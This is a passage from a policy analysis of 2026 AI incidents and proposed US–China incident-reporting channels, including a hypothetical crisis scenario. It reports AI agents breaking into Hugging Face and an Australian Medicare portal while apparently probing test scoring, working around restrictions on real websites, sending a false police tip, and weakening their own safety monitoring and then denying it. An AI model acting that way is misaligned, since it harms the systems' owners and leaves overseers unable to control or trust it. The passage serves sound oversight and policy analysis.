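One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. He complains that the public was worrying about rogue AI while a chatbot under direct human supervision nearly misled the United States into fighting China.

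Biddle is right that the false report deserved more attention, but he exaggerates the danger. If the source was right about the report, a boarding party would have found no weapons components, and the two governments would have argued about an illegitimate search. They have been through worse without going to war, including the Belgrade embassy bombing and the collision near Hainan, both of which killed Chinese citizens. Shooting on board, or a Chinese warship nearby, would have made escalation more likely, particularly because American forces in the region were already fighting. The operation could easily have caused a serious crisis, but war would have required several more wrong decisions.

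### How Chinese commentators read the false report

Chinese state media treated the affair mainly as American carelessness. *最新爆料！美军险因AI军情报告冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, relayed an item from the state broadcaster's website under a hashtag saying that AI had nearly fooled the US military. Two days after CNN's report, the English-language *Global Times* used the case to argue for cooperation. In Feng's article, Shen Yi of Fudan University calls US–China cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for crisis management and adds that the two countries need not share core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

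Some Chinese internet users were less willing to accept the explanation and, according to 环球时报, accused the US military of blaming AI for its own existing weaknesses. They cited the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and the mistaken American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. An even closer precedent is from 1993, when Washington wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. The commenters had a point, since an analyst and several officers had believed the chatbot without checking. Their reaction also suggests that a true account of an AI error can still sound like an excuse.

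环球时报 told Chinese readers that, according to the false report, the ship was taking the components to Iran. AFP noted that CNN had not said where the ship was going. The added destination is a small and plausible detail, but it makes the American accusation against China more serious.

This mild reaction is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond in a crisis. The operation had been cancelled months earlier, nobody had been hurt, and the American press had already described it as a mistake. That same month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so Beijing also had a diplomatic reason to avoid a dispute. After the Belgrade bombing, which did kill people, China rejected a much more detailed explanation.

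### When people learned of the companies' incidents

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved no military forces, but the AI systems themselves took actions that nobody had intended. The table gives the main public dates.

| Incident | Event | Detection and notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | Australian government told in September | By 23 September |
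| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | By 23 July | By 23 July |
| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip to police in Philadelphia | July | About two months later | October |

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, two to four months later depending on the exact dates. By comparison, the Soviet Union took two days to admit the accident at Chernobyl, and Israel admitted its attack on the *Liberty* within three hours.

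A delay of this length can come from slow detection, slow reporting or both. Software that monitors agents would help with detection, but only a rule or an agreement can make a company report what it finds. California's 2025 reporting law would probably not have helped, because it focuses on deaths and serious injuries.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable", though its direct effects were minor. The government responded by planning new regulation. It treated OpenAI as a company that had behaved badly and did not accuse the United States of spying. But Australia is an American ally, and it received an explanation when it learned of the breach. A rival whose own technicians had found the intrusion in July would have had no explanation for two months, and good reason to examine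 what else American software was doing in its networks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This case became public much faster. By 23 July, the news outlet Politico was linking alarm about the hack to a bill in Congress that would require a "kill switch" for AI systems.

In August, the month after the attack, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. An outsider would have had great difficulty guessing this before METR's report appeared, because a coordinated intrusion by hundreds of agents looks much more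 like the work of an intelligence service than like a test that has gone wrong.

According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code. This is useful evidence that nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in, because an attacker has little reason to sabotage its own tests. A government's visible attempt to destroy its own stray missile would be convincing for the same reason. But such evidence helps in a crisis only if the company finds it quickly and admits that its computers were vulnerable.

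OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In AI safety, the phrase means an accident that warns of worse ones to come, but a navy fires a warning shot on purpose. A translator who knew only the military meaning could make an admission of failure sound like a threat. A much smaller ambiguity, in the phrase "Comrade Kosygin", puzzled Soviet operators in 1967.

### The cases Anthropic reported

Anthropic published its cases over several weeks. Reuters reported on 9 September that the company had disclosed a fourth cybersecurity incident, involving an early version of its model Claude. On 9 October Anthropic released *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic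 considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently misled nobody, but the police were angry about the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which they called "unacceptable".

The false tip and the report about the Chinese ship both contained claims invented by an AI system, but their effects were very different. Police receive many worthless tips from strangers through their websites and have ways to filter them out. The claim about the ship came through official channels in an official format, and officers prepared to act on it. A false statement by an AI system is therefore more dangerous in a channel that people trust.

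### What the intruders looked like from outside

An investigator who recognises a company's model in an attack still does not know who directed it. In September, Anthropic announced that it had stopped an Iran-linked user from using Claude to collect information on American naval forces. According to Schuler, the user had Claude help build ship-tracking software and research weaknesses in the ships' satellite terminals and control systems. Within weeks, then, models from the same family had been used by people connected with a hostile state in one case and had acted against their developer's intentions in another.

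AI attacks ordered by people are also becoming more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers using AI tools had become markedly more active since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some of them used cheap models that anyone can download. A victim who finds traces of an AI agent will usually be right to suspect a criminal or a government, so when a rogue system is responsible, the developer has to supply evidence of it.

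The best evidence is probably the developer's record of what instructions the agent received. Asking the agent may not help. In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's view that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. If a developer with full access to its records cannot explain an agent's behaviour, a foreign government without that access is unlikely to be able to.

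After the companies identified the cause, public argument turned to what kind of failure had occurred. Biddle compares the agents to guided missiles that veered off course after launch, and objects to commentators who saw signs of bad intentions in the software. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI law covers such tests.

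These governments disagreed about the law, but all treated the incidents as negligence rather than an American attack. They had advantages that a rival in a crisis would lack: friendly or at least normal relations with Washington, no worrying signs of military preparations, and a company that accepted responsibility. None of the known victims was a Chinese or Russian government system, so the events of 2026 don't show how Beijing or Moscow would interpret a similar intrusion.

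### What competition kept out of public view

Companies have a reason for secrecy that Cold War militaries did not, because a frank report may help a commercial competitor. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

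The motive for the redactions could also affect an incident report, although the redactions themselves did not conceal an accident. A full account of why an agent misbehaved may reveal how the company trains its models and what an unreleased model can do. The details a competitor would most want could also be the ones that would best convince a rival government that nobody ordered an attack.

Readers of METR's assessment got a conclusion without most of the supporting data, much like the Russian officers at the joint warning centre in Colorado. But this time someone outside Anthropic had seen the evidence. METR also criticised Anthropic, saying the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An independent check like this can reassure the public without giving competitors the details. It would reassure the Chinese government less, which did not choose the evaluator and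 cannot test its judgement.

Commercial pressure can also encourage disclosure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to keep its investor filings up to date. In an amended filing on 10 November, which competitors and foreign governments could also read, it said it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### What the companies chose to publish

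The companies were more open about their failures than the competition argument alone would predict. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic's October report included an embarrassing false tip that had done almost no damage and the public might never have noticed. The Pentagon published nothing about the Chinese ship and did not respond when CNN asked.

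Self-interest explains some of this openness. The companies knew that the victims or journalists might publish first, and a company that reports its own mistakes can choose the wording and announce a remedy at the same time. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a leak of any further case would have been especially damaging. The 19 cases are only those OpenAI had found and decided to release, so they don't measure how often its agents misbehave.

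Most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June, and it was still adding new ones in October. A report published months after the event is useful to researchers and regulators, and Beijing and Moscow can read it on the same day as everyone else, without any government having to approve a message. But a rival that had detected one of these intrusions during a military crisis would have had to decide how to respond long before the explanation appeared.

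## The US–China AI incident channel and the designs proposed for it

On 25 and 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced that they would set up an AI incident channel. The announcement was a few sentences long and left nearly every practical question open. Researchers have proposed designs that answer some of them. But a channel can work well only if companies tell their own governments about accidents far sooner than OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach.

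### Proposals from 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability*, suggested that countries agree on rules for encounters between autonomous military systems, much as the American and Soviet navies had done for their captains in 1972. Two years later OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), list six measures:

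- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of models and systems
- labels that show where content came from
- joint testing and crisis exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

The participants pointed out that most developers are not governments, so many of these measures would have to involve companies as well.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found this gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing. In 2024 Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, argued in Lawfare that the two countries needed a hotline specifically for AI incidents.

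### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

In Beijing during President Donald Trump's May 2026 visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that they planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed on talks between their governments about AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he speaks of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but does not mention a protocol.

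Neither government spoke publicly about a channel for accidents in May, but by September the United States was proposing one. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in probably helped change the agenda, since Bessent mentioned it when he described the talks.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, and that it kept its export controls on chips out of the discussion. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. But in an interview summarised by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line, and he hoped they could next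 agree on the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors.

Bessent also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, "not a group of agents". This position could make disclosure easier, because a government that blames the company can report an accident without admitting fault itself. Beijing would be persuaded only if it believed that the company had acted independently of the US government.

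China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade officials meet often and have a reason to keep talking, but this arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China has previously suspended talks to show displeasure over unrelated issues.

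### The American and Chinese texts

The White House announced a formal AI agreement with China late on 25 September, the day President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its version the next day. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written earlier on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement.

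*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions together. They are almost identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

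The two versions also use different names for the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The mismatch is harmless in a communiqué, but an urgent message about an "SI incident" could alarm a reader who did not know that Washington uses the term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on the message's heading in both languages.

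Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News. They might therefore use one channel to discuss an accident with a military AI system and another for an accident at a company. Neither government has explained how officials should choose between the channels, or what happens when a company's software damages a military network.

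Both governments soon set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign ministry wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, but Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman also welcomed further talks with Washington. This disagreement need not affect the incident channel, since the two countries can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on who should write global rules for AI.

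### What the November meeting settled

On 10 November Bessent described his plans for the dialogue to the non-profit National Committee on US–China Relations. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and described the direct channel for serious incidents as already agreed. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

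Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new American restrictions on AI chips. The leaders discussed AI, so some exchange took place on time, but the published accounts contain nothing about a separate session of the new dialogue or about the incident channel.

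Accounts of the summit also differ on what the leaders agreed. After returning to Washington, Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one.

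If Bessent is right, the understanding covers more than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because people were involved at every step and believed the chatbot.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and that plan could settle some details of the channel.

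### A voluntary civilian channel

The most detailed public design came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shortly after the Beijing summit. Elmgren and Koh propose a channel only for urgent incidents. An event would qualify if an AI system endangered life or property seriously enough to require "an urgent large-scale response". Their examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system, a hijacked AI system that attacks vital infrastructure in several countries, and a group that steals a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and spreads them around the world.

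The channel would have three tiers, with rules for when and how to use each. The tiers draw on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to it. Elmgren and Koh call the second activity "notification" because "reporting" suggests a duty to a regulator, and their channel would be voluntary. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the staff in practice.

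One proposal suggests the State Department as the American host because it already runs the risk reduction centre that exchanges notices with Russia. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests new models by agreement with the main developers, would provide technical knowledge. In one version, a State Department official would direct the centre, with a deputy from CAISI.

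For China, Elmgren and Koh suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical experts. The regulator has such experts and is close to the political leadership. They hope it could pass an alert to engineers without first sending it up the political hierarchy, which would be a considerable change from earlier crises. But even if the regulator is allowed to read a technical message immediately, it may still need the leadership's approval to reply.

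The proposal calls for civilian hosts because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen. It also calls for formal recognition, with provisions for renewal, so that the arrangement doesn't depend on the few officials who set it up.

Messages would contain only technical facts, preferably on a standard form based on existing incident databases and the OECD's reporting framework. The governments would not use the channel to argue about attribution, exchange intelligence or dispute AI policy. They would use other channels for attacks clearly attributed to a state.

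Excluding state attacks is sensible in principle but difficult in the first hours of an incident. A country that finds hundreds of foreign AI agents in its networks does not yet know whether their presence is an accident, and this is what it most wants to find out, but the question is outside the channel's scope. The sender can partly get around this by reporting facts that bear on intent, such as when the agents started, what task they had and when the company tried to stop them, and letting the receiver draw its own conclusion. But if the rules let either side close the channel as soon as it suspects an attack, the channel will be unavailable when an explanation is most useful.

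Elmgren and Koh expect some Americans to object that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has done before. They answer that neither government will use its participation as leverage if both believe they need the channel about equally. They see signs of this belief in China's emergency planning and in the concern that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model caused in both capitals. Their hope is reasonable, but the balance can change. After a series of accidents by American companies, for instance, China would gain much more from receiving alerts than from sending them, and Washington might become less willing to report accidents.

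### A standing dialogue

The institute's later design is broader. Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, with a format borrowed from the 1998 maritime agreement. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren think the governments can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

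Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for particular subjects. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both military and civilian matters. The two sides would adapt their existing maritime meetings, defence policy talks and defence telephone link to handle physical accidents involving military AI, such as a drone collision.

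The designs are compatible, since participants in the dialogue could write the procedures that the channel follows. They differ most on whether to include the military. The civilian channel has some protection from disputes between the armed forces, but it leaves out the people who would have to decide whether to raise an alert. The dialogue includes them, but political disputes could interrupt it, as they interrupted the maritime meetings in 2022.

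| | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sudden AI event that requires an urgent, large-scale response | For the dialogue to define | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Hosts | State Department with CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the internet regulator | Appointed representatives, with specialist subgroups | None named, but Treasury and trade officials led the talks |
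| Content | Technical facts on a standard form | Risks, incidents, domestic rules and later reviews | Alerts, and best practices for testing models |
| Exclusions | Attacks attributed to a state, attribution, intelligence and policy disputes | Subjects outside an agreed narrow scope | Chip controls, at least in the American proposal |
| Military systems | Outside the channel's host agencies | Included, partly through existing defence links | A separate memorandum on crisis communications |
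| Regular contact | Routine exchanges between emergencies | Regular meetings | A dialogue, with an exchange due in November |

### The case for modest technical exchange

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October 2026 Brookings Institution discussion in which experts considered how to make the official dialogue practical. The case made there for modest technical exchange does not depend on the two countries trusting each other. Engineers can compare how they test whether a model obeys a shutdown command without revealing how they trained it. They would also learn each other's vocabulary and meet the people who might have to explain an accident.

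A dialogue about testing also carries risks. A test that measures how well a model attacks computer networks also reveals which attacks its designers consider feasible. Companies that withheld evidence from the public because it might help competitors will be reluctant to send it to Beijing. Cordial meetings about testing can also postpone harder decisions about who will answer an alert. The first exchanges could avoid most of these problems by using old models and invented incidents. For example, each side could write an alert about the same imaginary accident and see whether the other understood it.

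Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that the two sides should develop a habit of talking before the first crisis. The risk reduction centres developed this habit through routine notices, but a channel restricted to large emergencies might never do so.

### Where to set the threshold

The definition of the trigger matters a great deal, because none of the known incidents of 2026 clearly required an urgent, large-scale response. The break-in at Hugging Face came closest, and might have qualified if the agents had also entered Chinese networks. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify. The false report about the Chinese ship probably would not either, because officials caught the error before any harm occurred.

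Lowering the threshold would bring in more of these cases but also many trivial ones. If ten companies each reported 19 cases a year, the number OpenAI had published by mid-October, the channel would carry 190 alerts a year, or almost four a week, most of them about events that had no effect on the other country. The staff could handle that many, but they might come to treat alerts as routine and overlook a serious one.

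A better test might be whether an incident has touched the other country's systems or forces, or could look to it like an attack. The first condition is fairly objective and would include small intrusions that alarm the victim. The second requires the sender to guess how its rival will see the incident, which was also the weakness of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Governments could reduce the guesswork by listing cases in advance, such as AI agents escaping from a cybersecurity test or a faulty AI report that causes military forces to move. Other incidents could go into a monthly summary.

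EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models". Defining incidents by ownership works for a system like Claude, which Anthropic runs itself, but works poorly for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run anywhere. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer may know less about the attack than the hospital does. The governments would need to decide whether the duty to warn belongs to the country where the model was made, the country where it was running or whichever country notices the incident first.

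### Staff, deadlines and the receiver's duties

The channel needs people on both sides who can read an alert at any hour and have permission to acknowledge it. The agencies proposed as hosts could provide them, but neither government has said it will use those agencies. If the Treasury keeps the lead because it negotiated the agreement, it would have to bring in technical staff and connect them to the military. Chinese officials from the trade talks would have the same problem.

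A deadline is only useful if everyone knows when it starts. Suppose the two governments promise to warn each other within 24 hours of learning about an incident. A company takes three days to notice that its agent has escaped and another 15 days to tell the authorities. The rival then hears about it after

3 + 15 + 1 = 19 days.

Cutting the governments' deadline to one hour would save only 23 hours. If the company had to report within a day of noticing, the total delay would fall to five days, even with the 24-hour rule. Better monitoring by the company could reduce it further. The governments have so far negotiated only over the last part of the delay, which is the shortest in this example.

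Allowing an incomplete first message would also help. The sender could give the time of the event, the systems affected and a contact, and mark everything else as unknown. Corrections would then look like a normal part of the procedure instead of a changed story.

The receiver's duties have had even less attention. At a minimum, it could confirm that the message had arrived and put its engineers in touch with the sender's. It could also search its own networks and report what it found, but that would show the sender which systems it monitors and how well. The sender will want the alert kept confidential, while the receiver may have to warn hospitals or power companies. A government that receives an honest warning also has to decide whether it may demand compensation. If each alert leads to a lawsuit or new sanctions, governments will soon send fewer of them. An agreement could say that an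 alert is not an admission of liability, without promising no consequences.

### What developers must tell their own governments

Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a mature system for reporting AI incidents, but they would start building the channel now because negotiations also take time. The existing rules differ greatly in how quickly they require incidents to be reported.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
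|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Critical safety incidents, mainly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
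| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Serious network incidents, whether or not AI is involved | 1 to 4 hours |

California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must clearly increase the risk of a catastrophe and occur outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agent that weakened its safety monitoring and then denied it resembles this description, but the company could argue that the risk was never that large. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires faster reporting but is also a state law. Federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents.

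The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five after a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying its own weights to another computer. It has ten days after a death and 15 after other serious harm. The Commission could therefore learn about an American company's accident before the US government does.

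China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The plan is a framework for officials and sets no detailed reporting schedule for AI developers. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour and most other network operators to do so within four hours. These rules would probably cover an escaped AI agent breaking into a Chinese network, but they might not cover a chatbot giving an army officer false information.

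Beijing could thus know about a serious intrusion on the day it happened, while the American company responsible still had two weeks to inform California. China would probably send the first message on the channel, asking what had happened, and the American official who received it would have no answer. Washington could reduce this risk without a new treaty by requiring developers to tell one federal office immediately whenever their systems enter a foreign network. Chinese officials, by contrast, may learn of an accident within hours, but Beijing will not necessarily tell anyone else.

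### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and promised outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

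The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. It could still help the bilateral channel indirectly, because a company that has prepared an alert for its partners in Paris can send the same text to Washington within minutes. It could also cause embarrassment if an American company's warning reached French officials and then the press. Beijing might then read about the accident before the US government had decided what to tell it, as Moscow did with the false alarm of November 1979.

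## How an AI accident could be misread and escalate during a crisis

No AI incident in 2026 is known to have damaged a rival's important systems during a military confrontation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds little direct evidence of how conflict affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. A hypothetical case can still show what each government would know when it had to decide.

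Suppose the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese forces are exercising around the island and American carriers are on their way. A company in California is testing AI agents on a logistics task. The agents get onto the open internet and break into a Chinese firm whose software schedules cranes and trucks. Two container ports on the coast facing Taiwan stop working. Nobody in the American government or at the company ordered this.

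### What each side would see

Port staff notice within minutes that the cranes have no instructions, but they don't know why. Chinese rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within an hour, so Beijing could hear about the stoppage almost immediately. The developer has a record of what the agents were doing and could be the first to explain the stoppage, but only if someone there checks the record. The US government may well learn about the accident from Beijing.

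Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American developers report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. That would help once the company had noticed the problem. But the proposal focuses on systems released to the public, so it might not cover agents that escaped from an internal test.

Chinese technicians find that hundreds of intruders used stolen passwords and that their traffic came from American data centres. They may recognise the model but not know who was directing it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against infrastructure in several countries. Beijing therefore knows that a model's maker and its user can be different. But in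 this crisis the obvious suspect is the American military, which would have good reason to close ports facing Taiwan.

American officials have practised the reverse case. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Washington research institute ran in July 2026, in which members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks during a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 recorded operations played Beijing. It concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. CSIS thought the attacker gained mainly from the delay while American leaders tried to work out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or beginning an attack. The game's rules determined the length of the disruption, so it is not a forecast. But a Chinese officer who had read about the exercise would find it hard to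 believe that American software had stopped two ports by accident.

### What Washington could truthfully say

The table is based on the assumption that the developer investigates quickly and phones Washington as soon as it finds something. The companies in the 2026 incidents were often much slower.

| Time after the ports stop | What the Americans know | What Washington can truthfully say | What it cannot yet say |
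|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Little beyond what Beijing or the press reports | It has Beijing's message, knows of no order to attack the ports and is checking | That no American agency or company is involved |
| 12 hours | The developer has recognised its own agents and is stopping those on its computers | A company's agents caused the stoppage, officials have found no government order, and China should block certain addresses | That every copy has stopped |
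| 72 hours | The developer has reconstructed the agents' task and commands | What the task was, when the agents left the test and which systems they are known to have entered | Why they chose the ports, or that none remain hidden |

After one hour, officials will be tempted to deny any American involvement in the stoppage. A White House adviser may sincerely believe that denial, but nobody can question every agency with a secret cyber programme in an hour, let alone every AI company. Once Chinese technicians identify an American company's AI agents, a denial made in good faith will look like a lie.

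By the twelfth hour, Washington has something useful to report but risks claiming more than it knows. The company may have stopped all the agents it can see while copies continue to run on rented computers elsewhere. If Washington announces that the problem is over and a third port then fails, Beijing will trust the next message less.

Waiting for the fuller account at 72 hours avoids that mistake, but by then China may have traced the intrusion and told its public that the United States attacked. Both governments would then find backing down harder, as they did after the 2001 collision near Hainan.

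Washington might also delay to protect itself or the company. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions on FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals used for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company's interests meant admitting a failure of governance. An American administration that had promoted the developer of the port agents would have a similar reason to ask for another day to investigate.

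### Where retaliation could begin

Beijing's mildest response would be to disconnect the ports and ask Washington for an explanation. It might instead break into the developer's computers to stop the agents, and this might succeed. Chinese officials would regard the break-in as self-defence, but Americans would see a Chinese attack on a leading AI company in the middle of a Taiwan crisis. The break-in could also destroy the logs that the developer would need to prove that the incident was an accident.

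China might also retaliate against American ports. If the developer had not yet told Washington about its agents, American leaders would think China had struck first, and each government would believe it was answering an attack. Most dangerously, Chinese commanders might decide to move against Taiwan before they lose more ports. That is much more likely if they had already been preparing to do so.

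Washington could also make matters worse. Officials who expected retaliation might raise the readiness of American forces before explaining the accident. Beijing would see its ports fail and then see the US military prepare to fight, the same order it would expect in a planned attack.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario with a similar chain of events, in which a military AI misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, China responds rapidly, and both sides mobilise AI-directed systems. The estimated cost is $5.5 trillion (range $1 trillion to $10 trillion), which is the average of two estimates for a US–China conflict over Taiwan. It is therefore an estimate of what such a conflict would cost, not of how likely an AI accident is to start one.

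### How far to believe an accident notice

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1) that the United States attacked the ports, the same as after an alarm in the earlier crisis example. Washington then sends a notice saying the stoppage was an accident. How much this should reassure Beijing depends on how often an attacker would send the same notice.

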